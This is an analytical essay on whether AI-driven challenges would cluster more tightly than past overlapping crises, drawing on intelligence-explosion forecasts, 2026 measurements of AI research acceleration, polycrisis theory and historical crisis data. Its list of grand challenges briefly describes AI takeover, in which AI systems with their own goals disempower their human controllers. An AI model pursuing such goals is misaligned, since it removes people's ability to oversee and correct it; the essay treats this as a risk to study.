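# Correlated arrival of AI-driven challenges compared with past multi-crisis periods

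## The question, and why one cause might make a difference

Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could present governments with many hard public decisions within a few years, on subjects as different as new weapons, the concentration of political power and the moral standing of software. Governments have faced overlapping wars, epidemics and financial panics before. This time, most of the decisions would have a common cause, the rising capability of AI systems. It is an open question whether a shared cause would make these challenges harder to handle than past overlapping crises, and whether the same AI systems would help officials enough to offset the added difficulty.

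*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) conveys the scale of the problem with a thought experiment in which everything people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, the thirteen-day standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

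Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different course, one "filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgment after the fact, but it bears directly on how having less time affects a decision.

The 31-hour figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because it comes from dividing thirteen days by ten, as if ships, construction crews and cabinet meetings all sped up together. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a uniform speed-up would change nothing, because the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. Their argument depends on uneven acceleration, in which technology speeds up while human thought, learning and conversation stay roughly as slow as they are now, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. For example, a president's four-year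 term would span forty years' worth of technical change.

They offer an equivalent scenario that isolates this mechanism. The century runs at its normal length, with the same technology, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have far less time to understand each development and just as much pressure to act on it, so the odds of a serious blunder would rise. The scenario assumes that an hour of waking thought achieves no more than it did before. If AI tools let a minister absorb in one hour what used to take ten, the two effects would cancel. The authors expect AI advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but expect human brains and institutional calendars to remain the bottleneck.

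Acceleration would also be uneven within science. Abundant AI labour would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because they can advance through reasoning and simulation. Drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less, because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. So even if the challenges share a single cause, some might arrive years after others because clinical trials and factory construction take time.

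### Terms

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI does much of the work of improving AI and of research generally, so that progress speeds up sharply. The *driver* is the underlying process that produces several challenges, in this case rising AI capability. A *challenge* is a development that forces consequential, hard-to-reverse public decisions. It may or may not become a *crisis*, which is a sudden event or series of events that harms many people in a short time and requires an urgent response. For example, cheap gene synthesis becomes a challenge once governments have to decide who may order which sequences, and an engineered epidemic would be a crisis. Diplomats could spend decades negotiating the ownership of asteroids without the issue ever becoming a crisis.

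The remaining terms concern the people who respond. *Load* is the number of challenges that need decision-makers' attention at the same time. *Handling time* is the time from when a challenge first needs attention until an adequate response is in place. *Capacity* is the largest load that decision-makers and their institutions can handle without their decisions becoming markedly worse.

### The list of grand challenges

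MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these developments grand challenges. In an AI takeover, AI systems with their own goals would disempower the humans trying to control them. Highly destructive technologies include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, vastly larger nuclear arsenals and machines that assemble matter atom by atom. Power could concentrate in very few hands, since a ruler with a loyal automated army no longer needs human supporters who might desert him. Value lock-in is the related danger that a regime uses surveillance, unwavering AI staff or binding technical commitments to entrench its views for a very long time. AI agents and digital minds raise questions about legal liability and whether some AI systems deserve protection or rights. Space governance concerns who may claim the resources of the Solar System and, later, other stars. New competitive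 pressures could reward the country or company that takes the most shortcuts on safety, and could lead societies to hand their functions over to AI bit by bit. Epistemic disruption covers changes in how people form beliefs, from mass persuasion to much better fact-checking and forecasting. Abundance is the task of capturing and sharing a large rise in wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse also include unknown unknowns, reasoning that even a careful forecaster in 1925 would have missed many later challenges.

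This is a forecast, and some of its items are much more speculative than others. Small drones and AI video surveillance already exist, but no working atom-by-atom assembler exists outside living cells. Decisions about one of the ten challenges can also affect others. A loyal automated army can be used both to concentrate power and to lock in values. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to seize power, or might put them in a stronger position to do so. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, warns in a shorter summary that the challenges could interact in confusing ways, and therefore argues against preparing for any one of them alone.

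### What a shared driver changes

A common cause can make a very crowded decade far more likely without changing the average number of challenges per decade. Suppose that ten challenges each have a one-in-ten chance of arriving in a given decade. On average one arrives per decade, whether or not they share a cause. If their causes are separate, five or more arrive together in only about one decade in 600. If a single driver brings either all of them or none, all ten arrive together in one decade out of ten. Real cases lie between these extremes, but a government that prepares for the average would overlook this added risk.

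How far AI would differ from earlier periods then depends on four claims:

- AI-driven challenges would be more correlated than those of past multi-crisis periods. If one came early, that would be good reason to expect the others early too.
- They would come faster, with less time between the first sign of a challenge and the point at which a response has to be in place.
- They would be harder to stagger, that is, to spread out in time, whether by design or through natural delays.
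- They would meet responders whose capacity AI has enlarged.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. A slow driver could produce challenges that are strongly correlated but decades apart, and the correlation alone would then do little harm. Fast challenges might still arrive at different times if some of them have to wait for factories and trials. The claim about capacity works against the other three, and how much it offsets them depends partly on which challenges people can leave to later, better AI systems. A common driver may even be an advantage, because slowing it would slow all the challenges it causes.

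### How likely the compression is, and how fast AI is moving in late 2026

The case for expecting a century of progress in a decade rests on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to match it, grows at least 25-fold a year. Roughly tenfold comes from the falling cost of running a model of given quality, and 2.5-fold from more computing hardware. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI's share is small, but once AI contributes about as much as humans, it soon accounts for most of the total.

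Research progress grows less than proportionally with effort, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The paper's model includes both effects, and in it a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, a little less than one doubling a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in total. The paper then raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which is still far below the growth in that scenario.

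That last allowance matters because, if laboratories and trials are the real constraint, more thinking adds little. The paper argues that progress is an average across fields, so great strides in mathematics and computing could raise it even if medicine stood still. This is a fair reply about overall progress, but it is weaker for the present question because several of the grand challenges, including new weapons, involve physical things that somebody has to build and test.

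The most striking measurement of the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The central finding, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success of agents at OpenAI on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR also tracks the length of task, in human working time, that the best models can complete, and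 it updated that measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the result at about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

METR's finding this autumn weakens, but does not eliminate, the previously fair objection that nobody had shown AI doubling the pace of AI research. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which would put AI's own contribution somewhat short of a doubling. The estimate covers one company over one year and relies on tasks that are easy to check. METR concedes that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic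 also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Other data show a much smaller change, or none outside a few fields. OpenAI's internal version of a capability index maintained by the research group Epoch AI puts frontier progress at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about a sixth higher than Epoch AI's own figure of 14 since late 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three metrics that show acceleration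 rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models did poorly on a task that requires judgment: when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks mislead about real work. He finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents finish with 80% reliability inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

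The evidence supports a real speed-up in AI development at one leading company, at least for work with checkable answers. Nobody has yet shown a comparable speed-up in research generally, which is the other half of an intelligence explosion and the source of most of the grand challenges. Forecasts of when AI might take over research therefore differ widely, depending on the kind of research. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in 2025 about research of every kind, thought it likely that AI would match human effort within two decades. The broader forecast could come true long after the narrower one, so a government planning its response could have about a year to prepare or nearly twenty, depending on which forecast it plans for.

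## How separate crises become linked

The example of ten challenges and one driver used the simplest possible link, a single cause that brings all of the challenges or none. But one crisis can also set off another, two can keep making each other worse, and several systems can weaken for years under the same pressure. Two frameworks, from overlapping groups of researchers, describe these links in detail, with cases mostly from oil, finance, food and disease. Both have drawn a good deal of criticism, some of it deserved.

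### Synchronous failure

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, object to calling simultaneous crises a "perfect storm", because the phrase suggests that the crises coincide by bad luck. They argue that stresses in several systems combine into one larger crisis, which then spreads around the world, and they trace this pattern to three long-term trends.

Three trends can link separate crises. The first is the growing scale of human activity relative to natural resources. One estimate put the world economy's growth since the 1950s at nearly twentyfold, and growth in the flow of resources out of nature and waste back into it at about sevenfold. The second is connectivity, as links for goods, energy and information become faster and more numerous. The third is homogeneity, as banks, farms and firms everywhere adopt the same methods, crops and software. Connectivity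 and homogeneity reinforce each other, and together they make a system fragile. Homer-Dixon, in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, compares such a system to a field of genetically identical corn, where the stalks stand close enough for a blight to jump between them and the blight harms every plant equally.

The same trends make systems harder to manage, because dense networks are hard to understand and require more decisions from the people running them. A global crisis also leaves fewer unaffected countries to send money and expertise to the rest.

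The emphasis on resources has led critics to call this work Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who wrongly predicted that population would outrun the food supply. *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?* (Drezner, 2023) notes that Homer-Dixon has argued for decades that scarcity would lead to more international violence, and that research has found little support for the claim. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the second framework, calls the charge a misrepresentation. The charge fits the 2015 paper fairly well, since its authors expect future crises to be more "biophysical in origin" and give a central role to the rising amount of energy needed to extract oil. It applies much less to the idea that stresses combine, since an ageing population, for example, can strain hospitals and public budgets at the same time without any resource running out.

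The 2015 paper describes a pattern it calls "long fuse big bang", in which stress accumulates slowly until it exceeds a system's coping capacity, and the system then shifts suddenly. Coping capacity is the system's ability to absorb pressure without catastrophic change. It includes the capacity of markets and ecosystems as well as that of decision-makers.

The combined effect of several stresses depends on whether they add or multiply. If they add, any one of them can overload the system if it is strong enough. If they multiply, each is necessary, just as an outbreak of malaria needs both the parasite and the mosquito. Suppose two stresses, each of strength 3, act on a system that can withstand a total of 10. Doubling one stress raises the total from 6 to 9 if they add, which the system survives, but from 9 to 18 if they multiply, which overloads it. Removing one stress reduces the total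 to 3 if they add and to zero if they multiply.

Up to this point, the stresses have mostly built up inside separate systems. Links between these systems have already synchronized their behaviour, so trigger events tip them into crisis at nearly the same time. The crises then merge and spread outward through the networks, in what the authors call a "ramifying cascade".

### Oil, credit and grain in 2008

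Their main case is the financial crisis of 2008–09, which they treat as a joint crisis of finance and energy. In the years before it, demand for liquid fuels grew by one or two per cent a year while older oil fields declined and new oil took more energy to extract. That left little spare supply. In finance, easy credit and light regulation encouraged lenders to bundle loans into securities and sell them on, so investors knew less and less about the houses that backed their investments. Rating agencies gave top grades to very poor assets, and the big banks came to depend on one another's solvency.

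The financial and oil systems were linked long before either failed. Easy credit financed growth in Asia, which increased oil consumption, and cheap oil had helped make it affordable to run the long supply chains that connected the world economy.

From January to June 2008, crude oil rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel, and in early June petrol in the United States passed $4 a gallon. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that this pushed the housing market into decline in the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, where many households had precarious finances and commutes of two hours or more. Mortgage defaults soared, and the securities built on those mortgages lost value. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, banks stopped dealing with firms whose balance sheets they could no longer assess. World trade collapsed, and falling demand lowered the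 oil price by nearly $100 in three months.

The paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about the trigger, and the petrol explanation is the weakest part of its case. It cites the economist James Hamilton, who found that in several American cities house prices fell and foreclosures rose with distance from the centre, as one would expect if commuting costs were hurting homeowners. But Hamilton's price data are from 2007, before petrol reached $4 a gallon, and the housing bubble had been largest in the outer suburbs, so reckless lending alone could have produced much the same pattern. It is much easier to accept that the financial collapse caused oil prices to fall.

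The food crisis of the same year supports the framework better. Between 2006 and mid-2008 the average world price of food nearly doubled. Good new farmland was scarce, extra fertiliser and machinery yielded less than before, and a growing and richer population wanted more grain and meat. Higher oil prices made farms more expensive to run and biofuel more profitable, so farmers switched some of their land to biofuel crops. A 2005 American law on petrol blending encouraged this further. Grain stocks were low after 2007, so an Australian drought had a larger effect than it would have had in a normal year. Brazil, India and Vietnam then banned some food exports, which protected their own supplies but raised prices for other countries. Riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

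Because oil played a part in both cases, the paper suggests that 2008 was one crisis of three systems. Its provisional hypothesis is that the energy system synchronises the other two. This moves the explanation from crises that affect each other towards a common cause. The paper presents only two cases, both from the same year and chosen to illustrate the framework, so they cannot show how often crises follow this pattern.

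### A definition of polycrisis

The second framework grew out of a debate about the word "polycrisis", which the French theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced in the 1990s. The word became popular much later, after the historian Adam Tooze's newspaper column *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022) described disparate shocks that interact so that the whole is worse than the sum of the parts. By January 2023 it was widely used at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The historian Niall Ferguson said there that it was "just history happening", and the columnist Gideon Rachman asked whether it meant anything.

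Lawrence and colleagues accept the critics' point that the term is used loosely. Collins Dictionary defines a polycrisis as several catastrophes at once. For Lawrence and colleagues, a global polycrisis occurs only when crises in several worldwide systems become causally entangled and this makes humanity's outlook much worse. The combined harm must differ from the sum of the harms the crises would have caused separately, and it is usually greater. A banking panic and an unrelated earthquake in the same week would therefore not qualify. Two entangled systems are technically enough, but they find the concept useful only for three or more, where the number of possible interactions grows rapidly. They also allow that several unconnected polycrises could be under way at once. The definition excludes enough cases to answer the complaint that the word is empty, although most people who use it mean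 something vaguer.

In the model, a crisis within a single system requires both slow stresses and a fast trigger, a relationship written with a multiplication sign. Stresses build up over years and are fairly predictable, while triggers are usually local and hard to foresee. In this account of the 2008 crisis, the trade in opaque securities and banks' dependence on one another were stresses, and Lehman's collapse was the trigger.

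The paper uses a picture from ecology to show how the two work together. A ball, representing the state of the system, moves around in a basin. The walls of the basin are the processes that normally pull the system back, such as prices that rise when supplies run short. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a push that would once have been harmless can send the ball over the edge. A crisis is the period after the ball leaves one basin and before it settles again. It may roll back into the old basin, where another crisis is likely if the basin is still shallow. Or it may settle in a new one, as the world economy did after 2008, with weak growth and very low interest rates until the Covid-19 pandemic.

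Slavery and imperialism don't count as crises in this framework because they were stable systems, even though they caused immense suffering for centuries. The Cuban missile crisis doesn't count either, because the nuclear war it threatened never happened.

### Six links and three pathways

Lawrence and colleagues then list six ways in which stresses, triggers and crises in one system can affect another.

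| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| One stress weakens several systems | An ageing population needs more health care and leaves fewer workers to pay for it |
| One trigger sets off several crises | Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions disrupted both energy and food |
| Stresses in two systems worsen each other | Hungry households spend less on schooling and business, and their poverty makes food harder to afford |
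| A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | A warming climate disrupts habitats, and a virus passes from displaced animals to people |
| A crisis adds to stresses or triggers elsewhere | Covid-19 widened inequality, and governments' emergency spending set off inflation |
| Two crises alter each other's course | A security crisis draws money and attention away from the climate, while climate damage intensifies conflict over resources |

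The last row includes a link that needs no physical connection. Two crises can affect each other just because the same ministers have to deal with both.

These links combine into three broader pathways, adapted from a comparison of thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems. In the *common stresses* pathway, one slow pressure, or several that interact, weakens more than one system. For example, as the best fossil-fuel deposits run down, companies use more energy to extract what is left. That adds to carbon emissions and strains transport and food production, which still rely heavily on those fuels. A driver such as rising AI capability would fit this pathway better than the other two.

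In a *domino effect*, one crisis leads to the next. In August 2010, after drought and record heat had damaged the harvest, Russia banned grain exports. World food prices passed their 2008 peak by the end of the year, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues consider them a likely trigger of the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December and spread to nearly ten countries in the Middle East and North Africa. This sequence did not require a single pressure to act on Russian fields and Tunisian politics at once. A government with large grain reserves could have reduced the harm partway through.

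In *feedbacks between systems*, crises make each other worse. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, which makes the pandemic worse. One proposed example of a longer loop comes from countries including Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka, where economic turmoil brings nationalist leaders to power and those leaders cut ties with the world economy. The economy then gets worse, which helps them blame foreigners and stay in office. Officials facing such a loop may be unable to solve either problem until someone solves the other.

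Feedback can also synchronize systems without a common cause. When several metronomes stand on a sliding platform, each one moves the platform and so nudges the others, until they all swing in unison. Musicians in an orchestra, by contrast, keep time because they all follow the same conductor. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart from the beat alone.

Sial (2023), in *Whose Polycrisis?*, objects that accounts of linked crises focus on systems and entanglements instead of the people who made decisions and profited from them. She asks who the "poly-perpetrators" are, and points to banks that speculated on food and to energy companies that profited from war. She also argues that talk of uncontrollable complexity suits the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, because it lets them keep offering loans and technical fixes for political problems. She considers the label "polycrisis"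 selective as well, since a ten-year-old in Afghanistan or Yemen has lived through multiple crises since birth, but commentators announced a polycrisis only when a war in Europe disrupted the world economy.

Sial's criticism applies less to the two frameworks than to the speeches at Davos. Lawrence and colleagues blame "neoliberal arrangements" for making the world economy both too connected and too uniform, and they propose objective criteria for what counts as a crisis, partly so that powerful actors cannot apply the word as they please. The 2015 paper names the rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's. But a diagram with an arrow from "financial crisis" to "inflation" leaves out the agency that sold the rating and the minister who chose whom to rescue, so the criticism still holds as a warning about how people use the method.

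Writers looking at the same crises disagree about whether they have a common cause. Sial thinks the workings of Western capitalism caused them and that the word "polycrisis" conceals this. Ang (2025), in *Why the Polycrisis can also be a Polytunity*, likewise complains that elites "fail or decline to diagnose the root causes". Tooze takes the opposite view and contrasts the present with the 1970s, when people across the political spectrum could still attribute their worries to a single cause.

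### How much is new, and what nobody has measured

Both frameworks predict that crises will strike together more often than chance would allow, spread faster than they used to and do more harm jointly than separately. *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, a reply by Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood to their critics, says that global risks are already "amplifying, accelerating and synchronizing". As evidence, it cites outbreaks of animal-borne disease from SARS in 2002 to Marburg virus, and warming, which it expects to speed up from 0.18°C a decade between 1970 and 2010 to 0.27°C a decade between 2010 and 2040. The warming figures show one stress getting worse more quickly. The list of outbreaks is weaker evidence, because better testing would lengthen it even if outbreaks were no more common. Neither shows that different kinds of crisis increasingly coincide, because that would require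 counting crises over time.

Critics also question what is new. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Andreas Kluth argues in The Business Standard's *So we're in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?* that interlocking causes and disproportionate effects are "old hat" and brought down the Western Roman Empire. Drezner finds nearly all of this pattern a century ago. The First World War helped spread the influenza pandemic through troop movements and censorship, and the war and the pandemic together left weakened governments, hyperinflation and democracies that turned inward.

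Homer-Dixon points out that humanity uses six times as much energy as in 1950, and that the population has quadrupled in about a century. He also notes that air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and that a new pathogen can now cross the world in weeks, when influenza took months in 1918 and cholera took years in the nineteenth century. These figures are good evidence that crises can spread faster and further than before, but they don't show that linked crises are new. Lawrence and colleagues accept that they aren't, since they count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the crash of 2008–09 as earlier polycrises.

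Kluth is right that links between crises are not new, but a narrow response to linked crises can still backfire. He advises people to pick a crisis they know something about and get back to work on it. That suits a vaccine laboratory, but it would have been poor guidance for the governments that banned food exports in 2008, each of which was working on its own crisis.

Measurement is a more serious problem. Lawrence and colleagues admit that they leave the threshold of harm "somewhat ambiguous", so two researchers could apply the definition to the same year and disagree about whether it contained a polycrisis. Their claim that the whole is worse than the sum depends on how much harm each recent crisis would have done alone, which they do not estimate. Similarly, the overload ratio in the 2015 paper requires measuring stress and coping capacity separately and in advance. Without such measurements,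 the only sign that a system was overloaded is that it broke down, which makes the explanation circular. After a crisis, researchers can also nearly always find some slow pressure that preceded it and some event that came just before it.

The World Economic Forum publishes the best-known maps of global risk, yearly diagrams in which lines join risks such as state collapse and the cost of living. Lawrence and colleagues point out that the lines show which risks are likely to appear together, not which ones cause others. A line between inflation and unrest would look the same whether inflation caused the unrest or a war caused both. The diagrams also omit cases where one risk makes another less likely. They are based on surveys of business leaders and experts, and scientists who rated the same risks generally thought them more likely and more harmful than the survey respondents did.

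### When shocks offset each other

The most substantial criticism concerns those missing negative links. In late 2022, the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that he doubted the crises in the news were strongly connected. He argued that anyone can draw arrows between headlines and that people readily see patterns that aren't there. If the connections are weak, a set of crises behaves like a diversified investment portfolio, in which something is usually improving while something else gets worse.

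Smith adds that the world has many buffers. When supplies fall, buyers cut back, and when inflation rises, central banks raise interest rates. A buffer often relieves problems other than the one it was meant for. China's slowdown in 2022 held down oil prices just as the war in Ukraine was pushing them up. The war led the European Commission to propose that renewables supply 45% of the EU's energy by 2030 instead of 40%. Smith calls the result a "polysolution". Drezner adds that a mild winter, probably connected with climate change, helped Europe get by without Russian gas. He also argues that if complex systems are as unpredictable as the theory's proponents say, those proponents have no grounds for presuming that a crisis in one system will make the others worse.

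Lawrence and colleagues agree that crises can dampen each other, but they argue that self-reinforcing loops are the greater danger because these can quickly overwhelm the safeguards. However, the loops they map in detail are all harmful, while most of Smith's examples are helpful. Both sides have picked their cases, and neither has counted how often crises worsen each other and how often they offset each other. Drezner's objection therefore still applies to any general claim that entangled crises must do more harm together, but not to particular links that researchers have traced, such as the one from oil prices to food.

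In the food crisis, farmers in the main wheat and maize exporting countries responded to high prices by raising output 25% to 30% the following year. Smith's mechanism worked well, but it took a growing season, and the riots had already happened by then. Buffers that depend on harvests, elections or new power stations help less when the next shock comes before they take effect.

Another limit of Smith's comparison with a portfolio is that diversification does little for an investor whose assets all depend on the same thing. The comparison is therefore least reassuring for a cluster of challenges with a single driver. His point about polysolutions may fit such challenges better, since one response is more likely to relieve several problems at once if they share a cause.

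## How to tell a shared cause from coincidence

A group of challenges that arrive close together is a *common-cause cluster* if one driver produces them and a *coincidental cluster* if they have separate causes. People living through a cluster may find it hard to tell which kind it is, because unrelated crises bunch together by chance more often than most people expect.

Suppose a country has ten serious crises in an average twenty-year period, and none of them affects the others. It then has one crisis in an average two-year window. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for independent events that occur at a steady average rate, gives the probability of exactly k crises in a window that contains λ crises on average:

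$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

With λ = 1, the chance of no crisis is 36.8%, of one is also 36.8%, and of two is 18.4%. These add up to 92%, leaving 8% for three or more. Twenty years contain ten separate two-year windows, and the chance that none of them has three or more crises is 0.92^10, or about 43%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 57%.

That figure is still too low for most purposes, because it applies only to windows whose start dates are fixed in advance. Journalists and historians pick out the worst two years whenever they begin, and if a window can start on any date, the chance rises to nearly 80%. The chance also depends on what counts as a crisis. If a looser definition gives twenty crises in twenty years, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten fixed windows will contain three or more. A run of three crises in two years is therefore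 very weak evidence that they share a cause.

### What a small shared cause changes

Chance produces modest clusters fairly often, but it very rarely makes several unlikely events coincide. A shared cause can make them coincide even if it accounts for only a small part of the risk. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often equipment will fail, represent this with a simple formula called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, such as a flood in the room that houses all the pumps, and that the other failures are independent.

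If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and are independent, both fail at once 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures instead come from a shared cause, that cause disables both 0.1% of the time. Each safeguard also fails independently 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide about 0.008% of the time. Both safeguards therefore fail at once about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the independent figure, although each still fails only 1% of the time.

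Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the risk of total failure a hundredfold if the failures were independent. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the third safeguard barely helps, because that cause still disables all three 0.1% of the time.

The beta-factor model lets the driver account for only some of the risk, unlike the earlier all-or-nothing example of ten challenges. It also implies that a shared cause matters most for rare events. If two challenges each have a 30% chance of arriving in some period, the chance that both arrive is 9% if they are independent and between 10% and 11% if a tenth of the risk is shared. Someone watching common events might never notice that difference, but the same degree of sharing makes two rare catastrophes many times more likely to arrive together.

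### Fifty years of national shocks

Few researchers have counted crises over time to see whether they increasingly strike together. Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, combined six datasets that cover 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They count shocks, meaning sudden events with noticeable impacts, and sort them into six categories:

- climatic, such as floods, storms and droughts
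- geophysical, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions
- ecological, which covers infectious disease and sudden falls in food production
- economic, meaning banking, currency and sovereign debt crises
- technological, such as plane crashes, explosions and oil spills
- conflict, meaning wars and terrorist attacks.

To measure co-occurrence, they list the types of shock that struck each country in each year and count every pair. A country that had a flood, a currency crisis and a civil war in 1991 adds three pairs to that year's total. They express the totals as a percentage of a theoretical maximum, in which every country suffers every type of shock every year.

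Co-occurrence of shocks rose worldwide between 1970 and 2000. It rose fastest in Asia, reaching nearly 1.75% of the maximum, while other regions peaked at between 0.5% and 1%. After 2000 it fell steadily everywhere except the Middle East and Africa, where it stayed roughly level. Pairs of shocks from different categories followed much the same pattern as all pairs. The authors conclude that their results challenge the assumption that shocks have become steadily more numerous and more simultaneous. This weakens the claim by Homer-Dixon and his co-authors that global risks are already synchronizing, though the data stop just before the Covid-19 pandemic.

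The most frequent combinations of shock categories were climatic with technological, climatic with conflict, conflict with technological, and two technological shocks. Among individual types, the three most common pairs all included terrorist attacks, which are about a hundred times more numerous in the records than any other shock. Without terrorism, the leading pairs were floods with currency crises, civil wars with currency crises, and floods with storms. The same weather often causes both storms and floods, but floods and currency crises may top the list only because both were common.

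Delannoy and colleagues stress that a pair shows only that two shocks struck the same country in the same year. A bank failure in January and an earthquake in December count as a pair. The method also misses many real connections. For example, a war that raises bread prices in another country produces no pair unless both countries have other shocks that year.

More frequent shocks produce more pairs, even if the shocks remain independent. If two types of shock each strike a country in one year out of ten, they coincide by chance in one year out of a hundred. If each strikes in one year out of five, they coincide in one year out of 25, so doubling the frequency quadruples the pairs. Recorded shocks did become much more frequent. Technological ones rose from about 25 a year worldwide in the 1970s to about 150 between 1985 and 2000. Better reporting probably explains part of this increase, and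 the authors list it among the biases in their data. They also suspect that a change in reporting explains the levelling-off after 2000. They do not calculate how many pairs chance alone would have produced, so the published figures can't show how much of the rise before 2000 came from more shocks, better records or stronger links.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's public summary, *The dynamics of polycrisis* (2025), describes the clustering of climate, technology and conflict shocks as "not just statistically significant", but the underlying paper reports which pairs were most frequent and includes no significance test.

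### Did cold weather cause the seventeenth-century crisis?

The best-studied candidate for a common-cause cluster dates from the 1640s. China's Ming dynasty collapsed, Portugal and Catalonia rebelled against the Spanish crown, and civil war spread through Britain and Ireland. Russian cities rose up in 1648, the Fronde revolt paralysed France, and Ottoman subjects strangled their sultan. Parker, in *Crisis and Catastrophe* (2008), lists 49 major revolts and revolutions around the world between 1635 and 1666, and argues that no other period saw so many states break down at the same time.

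Historians have argued about this "General Crisis" since Eric Hobsbawm wrote about it in 1954 and Hugh Trevor-Roper replied in 1959, according to *The General Crisis of the Seventeenth Century Revisited*. Many attribute it to strains between feudalism and capitalism, Handwerk (2011) reports. The alternative explanation is climate. The crisis fell in the Little Ice Age, several centuries when much of the Northern Hemisphere was unusually cool.

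Zhang, Lee and colleagues make the boldest version of this claim in *The causality analysis of climate change and large-scale human crisis* (2011). They collected data on sixteen variables, mostly for Europe between 1500 and 1800, and argue that cooling from 1560 to 1660 was the ultimate cause of the crisis. Cold shortened the growing season and reduced the grain harvest. Population kept growing at about 0.4% a year, so grain prices rose and wages bought less. Hunger followed, and average height fell by 2 centimetres in the late sixteenth century. Rebellions, migration and epidemics increased, and there were 41% more wars than in the milder years before. Europe's population reached its lowest point, 105 million, in 1650. The climate then warmed, and most of Europe recovered after 1660.

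The order of events fits this account. Harvests responded to temperature immediately, while famine, war and epidemics came five to thirty years after food per person began to fall. Every link in the study's causal chain also passed Granger tests, which check whether past values of one variable help to predict another. Reverse causation is of little concern, since rebellions and grain prices did not cool the hemisphere.

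The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Before calculating correlations, Zhang and colleagues smoothed each series to remove fluctuations shorter than about 40 years. Three centuries contain only seven or eight stretches of that length, so two unrelated series could easily appear to move together. This makes it less impressive that all 120 correlations between their variables were statistically significant. A later study by several of the same researchers, *Climate Change and Macro-Economic Cycles in Pre-Industrial Europe* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), found that climate had a significant effect on the economy only over the long term, so the case depends mostly on these slow movements.

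The paper also uses a grain price threshold to date periods of crisis, and reports that the results match historians' dates. But the authors set the threshold at the 1560 grain price, and 1560 is when they say the crisis began, so a start close to that year was guaranteed. A fairer test is that the same threshold also picks out 1264 to 1359, which overlaps with the crisis of the late Middle Ages.

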